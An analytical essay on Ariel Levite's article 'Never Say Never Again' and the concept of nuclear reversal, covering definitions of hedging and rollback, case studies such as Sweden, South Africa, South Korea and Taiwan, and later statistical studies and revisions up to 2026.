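# Ariel Levite's "Never Say Never Again" and the concept of nuclear reversal

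## The puzzle Levite addressed and how the article defined reversal

Nuclear reversal occurs when a state starts moving towards nuclear weapons and later turns back. In "Never Say Never Again", an article published in the journal *International Security* in winter 2002/03, the Israeli scholar and official Ariel Levite used the idea to explain why so few states have nuclear weapons.

Forecasters in the 1960s had expected many more nuclear-armed states. The former US nonproliferation envoy Adam Scheinman (2021) recalls predictions that 20 to 25 states could soon have nuclear weapons, and the journal's abstract of Levite's article mentions "nightmare proliferation scenarios" with dozens of such states. The worry had some basis, since the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested a bomb by the end of 1964 and other governments were showing interest. *The Third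 Nuclear Age*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, conveys the mood by quoting Tom Lehrer's satirical song "Who's Next?", which moves from France and China to Indonesia and South Africa.

Realist theory also suggests that the spread of nuclear weapons should be close to inevitable. Müller and Schmidt start from this theory in their chapter *The Little Known Story of De-Proliferation* (2010), which builds on Levite's work. Realists hold that no authority stands above states, so each must look after its own safety, and an ally may change its policy at the worst moment. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Scheinman points out that the total had not changed in thirty years, since South Africa left the group and North Korea joined it.

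According to the Carnegie Endowment's profile *Ariel (Eli) Levite*, Levite began a two-year sabbatical from the Israeli civil service in September 2000 to work at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, and he wrote the article as a visiting fellow there. He had published a book on intelligence and strategic surprise in 1987, and that interest shows in the article, much of which concerns bad data. From 2002 to 2007 he was principal deputy director general for policy at the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and Levite kept to that policy in a speech near Tel Aviv. According to the Associated Press report *Israeli Atomic Energy Official Describes Country as Nuclear 'Threshold State'*, he said that Israel had been on the threshold of producing nuclear arms at least three decades earlier, but he did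 not confirm that it had an arsenal.

### What a weapons programme needs and what the treaty forbids

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons. An enrichment plant raises that share, and weapons-grade uranium is about 93 per cent uranium-235, according to *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy* (Eisenstadt, 2023). Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant extracts it chemically from the spent fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, puts the amount needed for a first weapon at 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Producing that much is usually the hardest step in building a weapon, and the one outsiders can most easily observe.

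The fissile core then needs a warhead that sets off the chain reaction on demand, and ideally only then. The warhead needs an aircraft or missile to carry it. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) adds the less visible requirements of a working arsenal, such as trained units, command procedures and a doctrine for use. A programme can be well ahead in one of these areas and barely started in another, so two states equally far from a bomb may look quite different from outside.

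The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and place their civilian nuclear material under IAEA inspection. They keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

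A member can go a long way towards the bomb without clearly breaking these rules. Enrichment and reprocessing plants can serve civilian power as well as weapons, so a member can lawfully complete much of the hardest step. Brookings (2016) observes that any country with such a plant gets some way towards a weapon, intentionally or not, and that some members in good standing have kept the capability as a hedge against future threats. The IAEA's remit covers only fissile material and related activities. Levite and Dalton point out that no international body has a standing mandate to look for work on warheads or delivery. Eisenstadt reports that some scholars argue a member could manufacture weapon components without breaching the treaty, because its wording is ambiguous. Levite's definition therefore has to cover states that get this far and then stop.

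### The definition, clause by clause

Müller and Schmidt adopt Levite's definition of nuclear reversal for their own research. By their account, it covers states that begin activity aimed at acquiring nuclear weapons and later reverse it, even if they keep their nuclear ambitions.

A state's pursuit of nuclear weapons can begin in many ways, since Levite includes both states that worked alone and states that relied on help from abroad. In Müller and Schmidt's examples, Australia under Prime Minister Robert Menzies tried to buy weapons, while West Germany and Italy joined a project with France, a more advanced partner, in 1957 and 1958. A state can reverse course at any stage, even before it has a bomb.

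Unusually, Levite's definition does not require a state to give up its nuclear ambitions. A government that closes its weapons project has still reversed, in his sense, even if it keeps the scientists, the plants and the idea of resuming it. This also explains the article's title, since Levite expected that some of these states might, under certain circumstances, resume weapons development.

Levite distinguished states that started a programme and then stopped it from states that never had one. Most countries belong to the second group, and we can learn little from their abstention about why a government would change course. A country may stay out because it lacks a serious enemy, money or interest, but those reasons may no longer be enough once a programme exists. The Carnegie Endowment's *Abating Demand* argues that removing the original causes of nuclear ambition does not suffice in a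 state that has already started, because the effort itself has altered the state's bureaucracy. Müller and Schmidt use the same distinction for a practical reason. Researchers often know more about a state's first step into weapons activity than about any later one, and a government must make one or more decisions to return to no activity at all.

Levite's definition does not require proof that a government ever ordered its scientists to build a bomb. Other researchers have differed from him most on this point. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, date a programme from the year in which a state's highest decision-maker authorised it or, where the record is unclear, from a visible jump in nuclear activity. Egypt's classification depends on which definition is used. Jo and Gartzke leave it out because, they argue, it never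 obtained the large reactors needed to make plutonium, and so its ambitions never became an actual programme. They report that Levite lists Egypt among the states that tried and gave up.

If researchers require an order from a country's leaders, they exclude states that drifted towards a weapon without one. Without that requirement, a country whose leaders merely considered the idea is grouped with one that dismantled its finished bombs. The looser rule seems better for Levite's question, because a strict one would exclude many of the early and hesitant cases in which turning back was easiest. But it also makes a long list of reversals weaker evidence than it looks, since some of the states on it may have had very little to reverse.

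### From pursuit to rollback

The publisher's abstract describes hedging as a national strategy "lying between nuclear pursuit and nuclear rollback".

Pakistan began pursuing nuclear weapons in 1972. Jo and Gartzke recount that Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto told a group of scientists at Multan that year of his intention to develop them, and recruitment began. South Africa is an example of rollback. It had its first weapon in 1979 and built more in the 1980s, and in February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk gave instructions to end the programme and dismantle the devices. Rollback also covers a state that gives up a programme for good before it has any weapons.

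A hedging state deliberately keeps the option to build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but does not build them. Eisenstadt, who cites Levite among his sources, defines hedging as "pursuing, maintaining, or appearing to maintain a viable option" for producing the weapons with domestic capabilities. The definition covers appearances, which matter because a government may gain something from its neighbours' belief that it could build a bomb, even if that belief is exaggerated. It excludes a state that could only get a weapon by buying one. Eisenstadt's example is Iran, which largely halted its weapons work in October 2003 and settled on hedging after further secret efforts were exposed in 2009.

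Nuclear restraint is harder to place on the scale because it can occur at several points. A state shows restraint when it could build or expand a weapons capability but holds back. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and then, on Jo and Gartzke's reading, refrained from making weapons until the late 1980s. A state might hold back in this way to hedge, to save money or to please an ally.

A state reverses when it moves along the scale from pursuit towards rollback, however far it gets. Many states stop at hedging, which is why hedging is so important to Levite's argument. Until a late stage, a state that wants a bomb and a state that wants only the option build the same kinds of plants and train the same kinds of people. An observer in the 1960s who saw those plants would have forecast a bomb in both cases, and would have been wrong about the state that wanted only the option.

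The order of pursuit, hedging and rollback comes from Levite's article, but he used separate groups to classify actual countries. Jo and Gartzke reproduce three of his labels: "tried but gave up", "attained but gave up" and "still trying". These describe outcomes, not degrees of reversal. Finer gradations came later, most notably in Levite and Dalton's 2026 ladder, which gives an estimated time to a weapon at each rung. Later authors have also moved the boundaries between the terms. Eisenstadt restricts reversal to a state that halts and settles for hedging, at least for a while, and treats rollback as something separate. Under Levite's definition, a state may keep its ambitions but does not have to, so rollback is reversal taken to its end. Comparing counts of "reversal" across the literature therefore requires checking which meaning each author used.

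### Why the evidence is hard to read

Levite thought that earlier research had relied on biased and limited data, which might have skewed its theories. Müller and Schmidt use five problems he raised to criticise statistical studies that assign each programme a first and last year.

Governments keep nuclear weapons work secret, and much of it, such as computer calculations or small experiments with conventional explosives, leaves little evidence. Müller and Schmidt say they learned by pure chance of West German experiments relevant to weapon design, for which no documents have surfaced. The best-documented programmes are those that governments described in official histories, as in the United States and Britain, or that international inspectors later examined with some government cooperation, as in South Africa, Iraq and Libya. Conclusions about motive rely heavily on this small and unusual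 group.

It can also be unclear who decides, because military commanders, nuclear scientists or middle-ranking officials may start weapons work before any head of government has taken a position. In South Africa, the minister of mines let the Atomic Energy Board investigate nuclear devices in 1971, and Prime Minister John Vorster ordered the development of an explosive capability in 1974. Jo and Gartzke date the programme from 1971, even though their stated rule is to go by the highest decision-maker. The rule also fits India poorly. They record no Indian programme between 1966 and 1971, because Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had cancelled it, but they note that a group of scientists continued developing nuclear explosives from 1967 without authorisation.

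In other cases the leader knows about the work and approves it, but has little say in its direction. A leader's signature on a budget is then weaker evidence of intent than it seems. Levite and Dalton have since added that leaders may make such decisions tacitly to avoid a backlash, and may conceal their real intentions even in formal meetings with their own officials. If so, a written order or refusal would not always show what the leader intended.

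The fourth problem is that intense nuclear activity may aim only at the technical ability to make a weapon. Müller and Schmidt name Argentina and Sweden as examples. Sweden announced that it would not develop nuclear weapons, but its defence research institute continued to study how they work, officially to protect the country against them. The studies included the critical mass of a device and methods of detonating it, and differed little from weapon design. According to Müller and Schmidt, the institute stopped only after Sweden signed the NPT in August 1968. Researchers disagree about how to classify this work. Jo and Gartzke record a Swedish weapons programme from 1946 to 1969, while another widely used dataset, by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, records that Sweden explored the possibility but never had a programme. Researchers also disagree about Iran under the Shah. Jo and Gartzke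 infer a weapons programme from the surge of nuclear activity in 1974, while Müller and Schmidt believe that the Shah wanted only the option of building weapons.

A government may prefer to leave open whether it will build nuclear weapons. A cabinet divided over the bomb can truthfully tell opponents that it hasn't decided to build one and supporters that it hasn't ruled one out. Researchers who later search the archives for a decision may be looking for one that politicians deliberately avoided making.

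These problems bias the count of reversals in different directions. Secrecy hides programmes that began and ended without notice, so it makes reversal look rarer than it was. Inferring intentions from equipment makes reversal look more common, because it counts states that wanted only an option, or wanted nothing military at all, as having sought a bomb and given it up. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, came to regard the second error as the serious one, and wrote that alarmist estimates had ascribed weapons intent where there was little or no real desire for weapons. If so, governments changing their minds does not explain the whole gap between the forecasts of the 1960s and what followed.

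## Which states turned back, and how the article explained it

Levite surveyed what the publisher's summary calls a "surprisingly large documented universe" of reversals. In *Nuclear U-Turns* (2006), written for the US National Defense University, Hersman and Peters listed 18 states: Argentina, Australia, Belarus, Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia, Italy, Kazakhstan, Libya, Norway, Romania, South Africa, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland, Taiwan, Ukraine and Yugoslavia. Each had voluntarily made a lasting cut in its nuclear weapons capability or in its intention to have one. They left out Germany and Iraq, where force largely ended the programmes, and North Korea, which went back on its agreements.

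These states gave up different things. Australia repeatedly tried to get nuclear weapons from Britain in the 1950s and 1960s, and Müller and Schmidt think it had some reason for hope, because Britain was testing bombs on Australian territory. Australia had no weapons to dismantle when it stopped asking. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan ended their programmes before they had a weapon. South Africa dismantled bombs it had built, while Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine handed over bombs they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

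Some entries are uncertain. NTI's *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection* describes Argentina and Brazil as countries that considered nuclear weapons and then abandoned their programmes. Müller and Schmidt date Argentina's weapons activity from the early 1950s to the early 1990s, and Brazil's from the late 1950s to the late 1990s. But the political scientist Jacques Hymans, who had access to official Argentine papers, concluded that Argentina never wanted the bomb. If he is right, Argentina had no weapons programme to reverse. Müller and Schmidt reply that Hymans saw only a selection of the papers. They also argue from plausibility, finding it hard to believe that Argentina's leaders did not even discuss a bomb after India's 1974 test, while neighbouring Brazil was working on one.

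Levite's own wording does not settle such cases. CISAC's *Nuclear Reversal Revisited Again* (2004), the notice for a seminar he gave at Stanford, describes his argument as about government decisions to "slow or stop officially sanctioned nuclear weapons programs". A slowdown is therefore enough, but "officially sanctioned" fits awkwardly with a definition that does not require proof of a government order.

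### Sweden's slow retreat

Sweden signed the NPT on 19 August 1968. By then it had worked for more than 20 years on a programme capable of producing a nuclear arsenal, according to Physics Today's *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*. In the 1950s many Swedish politicians and officers had seen nuclear weapons as a means of defence like any other.

Design research officially ended in the mid-1960s, but the defence research institute continued much the same work in its protective studies, with the leadership's consent. Müller and Schmidt take this from the historian Thomas Jonter's study of declassified files. Some of the work is hard to explain as protection. The institute made and tested conventional explosive devices, and it calculated the smallest possible diameter of a shell with a nuclear charge, which is much less useful for planning shelters than knowing what a bomb does to people and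 buildings.

Sweden stopped its nuclear weapons work only after signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the analyst Johan Bergenäs, Sweden doubted that the nuclear-weapon states would ever disarm. In the negotiations it joined West Germany and Italy in insisting that members could leave at three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened their supreme interests. Sweden never used this right and became one of the leading advocates of disarmament.

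Researchers disagree about why Sweden stopped. The political scientist T. V. Paul argued that it wanted to avoid trouble with hostile nuclear powers. Müller and Schmidt think moral and political objections mattered more, and that Sweden's leaders used the security argument to save face and to win over officers who had wanted the bomb. If Müller and Schmidt are right, the reasons a government gives for turning back may be the ones that opponents of the decision can accept, which makes it hard to explain reversals from official statements.

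### Weapons built and weapons inherited

South Africa went furthest. It built six nuclear weapons of a simple gun-type design, which fires one piece of enriched uranium into another. It then destroyed them and joined the NPT by July 1991, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The government disclosed the arsenal only in 1993.

Müller and Schmidt say Levite accepted the view that de Klerk's government disarmed only to keep the bombs away from a future black majority government. They think this is probably wrong. In their reading of the main studies, de Klerk chiefly wanted South Africa to regain international respect, which it could not do with an illegal arsenal. His party also did not want the next government to take the credit for disarming. They add that it was South Africans with racist views who wanted to keep the nuclear option. SIPRI emphasises rare and profound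 changes in the country's domestic politics and security. On any of these accounts, the approaching end of apartheid was a major reason for disarming, so the case offers limited guidance about governments that expect to stay in power.

Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine acquired their weapons when the Soviet Union broke up. SIPRI puts the total at about 2,500 strategic (long-range) and 3,000 tactical (battlefield) warheads, the last of which went to Russia in November 1996. Ukraine's share was the third-largest stockpile in the world. Ukraine had no operational control of the weapons in Soviet times, but it could have developed them into an independent programme, according to HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague. After a contentious internal debate, it agreed in 1994 to give them up and received security "assurances" from Russia, Britain and the United States in the Budapest Memorandum. Belarus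 and Kazakhstan signed similar agreements.

All three countries gave up nuclear weapons, so they are clear examples of rollback. But none of them had set out to acquire any, which makes them poor examples of a state that starts pursuing the bomb and then turns back.

### South Korea and Taiwan under American pressure

South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for their defence. In 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that Asian allies would have to do more to defend themselves, and over the next few years 24,000 American troops left South Korea. Hersman and Peters recount that a secret committee set up in 1970 recommended a nuclear weapons capability to South Korea's president, the dictator Park Chung Hee. By 1975 France had agreed to sell South Korea a plutonium reprocessing plant.

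US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then threatened to withdraw all American forces. The administration also hinted at economic penalties and persuaded France to cancel the sale. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and ended its programme the following year. Jimmy Carter promised in the 1976 election campaign to withdraw American ground troops and nuclear weapons from South Korea. After he confirmed the plan as president in 1977, South Korea resumed its weapons design work, but slowed it in 1978 when Carter said the troops would stay. Small enrichment and plutonium experiments continued until 1982. As late as 2000, South Korean scientists enriched a small amount of uranium to 77 per cent.

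Taiwan's programme dates from 1967, three years after China's first nuclear test. Taiwan joined the NPT in 1968, just as it was starting the secret work, which the United States took almost nine years to uncover. American officials then threatened to cut off reactor fuel and hinted that arms sales and the security guarantee were at risk. They also required Taiwan to dismantle its reprocessing facilities, return plutonium of American origin, convert its main heavy-water reactor to a different fuel and accept American control of its spent fuel.

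Taiwan tried again in 1987, when it began building new enrichment facilities. American intelligence found them quickly. Taiwan gave in to renewed pressure in 1988, after the death of President Chiang Ching-kuo, who had long supported a Taiwanese bomb. US intelligence officers thought at the time Taiwan was one or two years from a weapons capability.

### Was reversal common, gradual and incomplete?

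Reversal was common, though the long lists exaggerate how common. Hersman and Peters list 18 states that turned back, twice the number that have nuclear weapons today. Three of the 18 had inherited their weapons. Of the other 15, only eight or nine had a programme under Jo and Gartzke's stricter rule, going by Müller and Schmidt's comparison of their own list with Jo and Gartzke's. That is still about as many states as have nuclear weapons now, so turning back was a normal outcome even among states that had made a serious start. The figure would fall further if Levite was right in 2019 that many states thought to want nuclear weapons had little real desire for them.

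It is harder to say whether reversal was gradual, because few cases have reliable dates for both the first halt and the actual end of the work. Four of the best-documented cases are below.

| State | Work began | First halt | Work ended | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweden | Late 1940s | Mid-1960s | After August 1968 | About 3 years |
| South Korea | 1970 | 1975–76 | 1982 | About 6 years |
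| Taiwan | 1967 | Soon after 1976 | 1988 | About 11 years |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1990 | 1991 | About 1 year |

Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan took years to stop, while South Africa stopped quickly. South Korea and Taiwan did not wind down steadily. Hersman and Peters compare the two countries' programmes to a rheostat, a control that turns an electric current up or down. For Argentina and Brazil, Müller and Schmidt give only start and end dates for the activity, some forty years apart, so we can't tell from them how slowly the governments abandoned it.

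Whether reversal was often incomplete depends on whether the claim is about the intentions or the capability that states kept. Hersman and Peters asked a panel of 13 experts to rate each country's intentions on a scale from rejection through passive and active hedging to active pursuit. The panel rated Taiwan's peak as active pursuit and South Korea's as active hedging. After rollback, it rated both as passive hedgers, one step short of rejection. It also judged that both had more capability in 2006 than before they turned back, because their industries had grown so much.

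Nuclear capability is a poor measure of whether a reversal was incomplete, since almost any rich industrial country keeps some. A government's intentions are a better guide, but the evidence for them is mostly expert judgement. Levite's definition also makes it easier to confirm the claim that reversals were incomplete, because it includes states that kept their nuclear ambitions. South Africa and the three former Soviet republics are the clearest exceptions, since they had no weapons left at the end.

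### Hedging and American influence

No single cause fits all these cases. South Africa disarmed as apartheid ended, Taiwan stopped under foreign pressure, and Sweden probably acted mostly for domestic reasons. Levite's explanation allows for these differences because it has two parts: hedging explains how a government could stop without making a final choice, and American policy helps explain why so many governments stopped.

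A government that must either build a bomb or renounce it will probably delay the decision or face a serious fight at home. Hedging lets it decide in smaller steps. Sweden, for example, could end official design work but keep the research going, and later sign a treaty it could leave. Hersman and Peters found that their cases "clearly support" Levite on this, because hedging gave governments intermediate stages at which to decide. Japan has stayed at such a stage for decades. Samuels and Schoff, who quote a description of Japan as "the most salient example of nuclear hedging", write that it has reserved the right to build an arsenal since the 1950s and keeps the capacity to do so, while relying on American forces to deter nuclear attack.

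According to the journal's abstract, proliferation stayed low "primarily" because the United States created a political climate that encouraged restraint. Besides threats to individual governments, this climate includes security guarantees, which reduce the need for a bomb, and trade controls, which make one harder to build. Scheinman credits American pressure with bringing international standards for nuclear trade into line with a 1978 US law. Some officials had thought in similar terms earlier. In 1968, a State Department analyst warned that states could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" under the NPT, withdraw, and quickly acquire weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. To reduce that risk, the United States had to keep a global presence so that vulnerable countries would not feel forced to decide.

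Müller and Schmidt think Levite views the American role too favourably. They argue that US policy also pushed several states towards the bomb, including China, India, North Korea and Iran, as well as Israel, which did not get the guarantee that Japan had. They point out that Levite himself noted that American policy had encouraged nuclear ambitions in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan that Washington then had to counter. American influence is also hard to isolate, because US pressure often coincided with a new treaty, a change of leader or technical problems.

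The South Korean case best addresses this difficulty. The country's nuclear programme changed direction with American policy. It started as American troops left in the early 1970s, stopped after Kissinger's threat, resumed after Carter's announcement and slowed when Carter backed down. Park ruled throughout and North Korea remained hostile, so neither a change of regime nor a fading threat can explain the pattern.

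Taiwan's case is less clear. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1979, but the next known attempt at a bomb came only in 1987. Losing the guarantee evidently did not lead Taiwan to restart its programme at once, perhaps because the Americans had already removed much of the equipment and plutonium. The final halt also came after Chiang's death, so pressure may not have been the only cause. The expert panel ranked foreign pressure first for Taiwan and the American guarantee first for South Korea, but it included former senior US policymakers, who may tend to rate American influence highly.

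On this evidence, American influence was decisive in South Korea and very important in Taiwan, both of which depended on the United States for their survival. Sweden, however, belonged to no alliance and had no American guarantee to lose, so these cases don't justify the word "primarily". In South Korea, the United States was also partly undoing nuclear ambitions that its own troop withdrawals had prompted.

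### Buying time

The publisher's summary describes buying time as "the key component of a nonproliferation strategy". This advice follows from the argument about hedging, because a government's leaders, enemies or domestic politics may change while it is still undecided, whereas delay only postpones the bomb if the government is determined to have one. In 2019 Levite made the related point that weapons programmes take long enough to mature to give outsiders real opportunities to influence how they end. In Taiwan, pressure held the programme back until after its most powerful supporter had died.

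Delay also has drawbacks. Hersman and Peters warn of "technology creep", the growth of weapons-relevant capability in a state that has no current plan to use it. South Korea had 20 power reactors by 2006. Delay works best when outsiders know what the state is doing, but they may not. The United States took about four years to discover South Korea's programme and about eight to discover Taiwan's. If the government's reasons for wanting a bomb have not changed in the meantime, it can resume its programme from a stronger position.

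Levite's title refers to this danger. By the time he wrote, South Korea and Taiwan had each returned to weapons work once after a period of restraint. Neither built a bomb, but Hersman and Peters thought in 2006 that either could restart fairly quickly, and that a weaker American commitment to its defence might be enough to make it try.

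## How later counts, tests and events changed the picture, 2004 to 2026

Within about a year of the article's publication, North Korea had left the NPT and Libya had given up its weapons programme. Researchers then began to count reversals more systematically and to test explanations for them statistically. Their results mostly support Levite's claim that many states reversed their nuclear weapons efforts, but researchers disagree about how many did so and why.

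### How many states turned back

Müller and Schmidt made the broadest count, finding that 37 states had engaged in nuclear weapons activity since 1945. Ten were still doing so at the time of the study, the nine nuclear-armed states and Iran. The other 27, or 73 per cent, had stopped. Müller and Schmidt counted a state if it ran nuclear facilities outside international inspection without clearly renouncing weapons, if its leaders repeatedly talked about acquiring the bomb or had the idea studied, or if it inherited weapons.

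Some of the 27 had little to give up. Canada is on the list because it took part in the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme that built the first bombs. The evidence on Chile is circumstantial. Chile had a territorial dispute with Argentina and a large nuclear research programme, and it accepted full international inspection only after Argentina did. Müller and Schmidt rely on a single unpublished paper for Nigeria. An Israeli air strike ended Syria's programme in 2007 and force largely ended Iraq's, so these two governments stopped without changing their minds.

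Removing doubtful cases lowers the rate slowly, because it reduces both the number of states that stopped and the total. If ten of the 27 states counted as stopping never sought a bomb, removing them would leave 17 out of 27, or 63 per cent. The rate would fall to half only if 17 of the original 27 had never sought one.

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counted 31 states that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. The ten fit today's nine nuclear-armed states plus South Africa. That leaves 22 of the 31 without weapons today. Under a stricter definition, which counts only states that launched a programme, the figure falls to eight of 17. Another published summary of Bleek's paper gives 16 programmes, which would make it seven of 16.

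| States included | Number | Stopped, or without weapons today | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Schmidt: any weapons activity | 37 | 27 | 73% |
| The same, without the three that inherited weapons | 34 | 24 | 71% |
| The same, also without Chile and Nigeria | 32 | 22 | 69% |
| Bleek: explored a programme | 31 | 22 | 71% |
| Bleek: launched a programme | 17 | 8 | 47% |

Bleek's figures are upper limits for nuclear reversal, because they include any state that has no weapons but hasn't given up trying to get them. Iran may be one such state.

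Loose wording can hide the difference between considering a nuclear weapons programme and starting one. According to a seminar notice from Harvard's Belfer Center, three times as many states have started and stopped weapons programmes as have acquired the bomb. That ratio matches Müller and Schmidt's list, but the list includes states that only considered a programme. By Bleek's count, ten of the states that launched a programme got the bomb and seven did not. Levite's claim therefore holds up well for governments that considered nuclear weapons, but much less well for those that committed to building them.

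### What the statistical tests found

The choice of cases also affects the explanation. Müller and Schmidt would add 14 states to Jo and Gartzke's list and 11 to Singh and Way's, and they argue that the omissions are systematic. The missing states include American allies that explored nuclear weapons, such as Italy and West Germany, and their absence makes alliances look better at preventing weapons programmes than they were. They also include states that stopped after the NPT took effect, and leaving those out makes the treaty look less effective than it was.

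Because the exact dates are unreliable, Müller and Schmidt used simple statistics. They sorted states into those with no weapons activity, those with continuing activity and those that had stopped, and compared five-year periods. They concluded that the NPT, once in force, is enough to make a state abstain from weapons activity or stop it if the state is democratic or becoming so. They made an exception for programmes that were already entrenched in a country's bureaucracy and politics when the treaty took effect.

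Their dates give this some support. By the end of 1970, 24 states had begun weapons activity. Only ten more did over the next 35 years, not counting the three that inherited weapons. Britain, France, India, Israel and the United States, the obvious democratic exceptions, had all started well before the treaty.

But the exception is hard to test, since the best sign that a programme was entrenched is that it survived. Of the 26 cases that had ended by 2005, 14 ended between 1986 and 1995, when the Cold War was ending and many countries were becoming democracies, so some changes credited to democracy may have come from a safer world. Müller and Schmidt date the end of South Korea's activity to 1986–90, a period that includes its move to democracy in 1987, but its earlier experiments had ended in 1982, under military rule.

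Mattiacci and Jones (2016), in *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*, used a multistate model, which estimates separately how likely a state is to make each move, such as starting a programme, acquiring a weapon or turning back. They found that nuclear latency, meaning weapons-relevant capability, makes a state more likely to pursue and acquire weapons, but also more likely to reverse. They argue that a capable state loses less by stopping because it can restart easily.

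This is good evidence for Levite's argument about hedging. It also means that the conditions that make reversal likely make it less secure. A government that agrees to stop because it can keep its enrichment plant can also resume its weapons program quickly.

Mattiacci and Jones's other main finding is that the nonproliferation regime (the treaty and the institutions around it) discourages states from starting a programme but makes those that already have one less likely to turn back. Müller and Schmidt, by contrast, think the treaty helps to cause reversals.

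The two findings conflict partly because they rest on different comparisons. Müller and Schmidt's claim is about the treaty in combination with democracy, while Mattiacci and Jones report the regime's effect on states with programmes in general. Iraq, Libya and North Korea, none of them democracies, all pursued nuclear weapons while they were members of the treaty. Cases like these could make the treaty look ineffective overall even if it worked well on democratic governments.

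Selection may explain more of it. If the treaty kept governments with only a mild interest in the bomb from starting programmes, the remaining programmes would belong to the most determined governments and would be harder to stop whatever the treaty did. Müller and Schmidt's broad list also includes several hesitant democracies, among them Italy, Sweden and West Germany, that stopped around the time the treaty opened for signature. A narrower definition would exclude some of these. Both studies still indicate that the treaty is weak against a well-established programme, and on this evidence its main value lies in preventing programmes from starting.

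That value depends on other members complying. Kaplow (2022) analysed weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010 and found that members were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when recent violations were more numerous. The explanation is that each member complies only while it expects the others to, and violations are evidence that they won't.

In *Delaying Doomsday*, the political scientist Rupal Mehta examines what outsiders can do once a state has a nuclear weapons programme. According to *nuclear reversal*, ScienceGate's listing of the book's chapters, she follows all states that engaged in weapons activity over time and tests statistically how their decisions relate to political, military and economic rewards and to economic and military punishments. Mehta concludes that reversal is most likely when a state faces the threat of sanctions, receives an offer that lets its leaders save face,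 and knows that military force remains possible. This fits the combination of threats and guarantees that the United States used with South Korea.

In *Delaying Doomsday*, a largely favourable review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Vivek Thangam objects that Mehta records sanctions only as present or absent, so a travel ban on a few officials counts the same as cutting a whole industry off from world trade. Thangam also points out that fear of attack is one reason states want nuclear weapons, so the threat meant to end a programme may have helped to start it. Another problem is that governments probably make their best offers to states that already seem willing to stop, which would make the offers look more effective than they are.

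India's case shows that a nonproliferation success can be temporary. Mehta recounts that the United States at first persuaded India to suspend its nuclear pursuit, but India exploded a device in 1974 and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state in 1998. Pakistan also advanced in stages. It reportedly began making weapons in the early 1990s but kept the fissile cores, warheads and delivery vehicles apart, and it tested in 1998. A researcher counting cases in 1985 could have listed India as an example of lasting restraint, and some of today's 27 reversals might likewise look different in twenty years.

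### How Levite revised the argument

In 2019, Levite argued that many states thought to have wanted the bomb never did. He blamed the error mainly on a failure to consider other reasons for nuclear activity, even activity that seemed unmistakably aimed at a weapon. He added that many later studies had used the same alarmist estimates to classify states and build theories.

If this is right, it weakens both the claim that reversal is common and the case for buying time, since a policy of delay will appear to succeed against any government that wasn't trying to build a bomb. But Levite did not say how many cases were mistaken, and the criticism doesn't apply to the clearest reversals, such as South Africa's and Taiwan's.

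In their 2026 paper, Levite and Dalton try to prevent this confusion by including intention in their definitions. They redefine latency as capability a state accumulates without any plan for weapons, and a threshold state as one that has taken hedging to its limit. They also attach rough times to each position.

| Position | What the state has | Time to a weapon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latency | General technical capacity, with no plan for weapons | More than 2 years |
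| Hedging | A deliberate option that it can still reverse | More than 6 months |
| Threshold | A programme covering fissile material, basic weapon design and delivery | 3–6 months |
| Device nearly ready | Separate components for a crude first weapon | Weeks |
| Weapons almost ready | Fissile cores and explosive packages, kept apart | Hours to days |
| Deliverable weapons | Assembled warheads on missiles or aircraft | Ready |

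A country's intentions do not always match the time it would need to build a weapon. Japan could probably build one within months, which would put it at or near the threshold if time were the only test. Yet Levite and Dalton see little public evidence that it has active plans for a weapons option. The new definitions are clearer than the old ones but harder to apply, because it is much harder to judge what a cabinet intends to do with enriched uranium than to estimate how fast a plant produces it. They also complicate comparisons with earlier work, since a statistical study that measures latency by a country's equipment will count as latent some states that Levite and Dalton would call hedgers.

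Levite and Dalton write that some thirty states explored nuclear weapons between the 1950s and the 1980s, and that most of those that "flirted with the nuclear threshold" stopped short or turned back. They also say that relatively few states decided to seek or sustain threshold status, which makes the claim about turning back weaker than it sounds. Of the states that went furthest, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea built weapons, Israel is widely assumed to have done so, and outsiders used force against Iraq and Iran. States seem to have often turned back early on, but rarely once they were close to a bomb.

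Levite and Dalton also give American policy a less dominant role than the 2002/03 article did. Security guarantees and pressure are now one of three overlapping explanations for why so few states stayed at the threshold. Some leaders may have judged that the benefits of staying there did not justify the drawbacks, and either went on to the bomb or settled for less. Others faced opposition at home, or feared that a programme large enough to reach the threshold would be politically impossible to stop there. Levite and Dalton say that none of these explanations can be proved conclusively. But they extend the American role to neutral Sweden, which they believe received a tacit promise of protection in the 1950s. If so, Sweden is a weaker counterexample to Levite's original argument than it first appears.

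### Libya, North Korea and Iran

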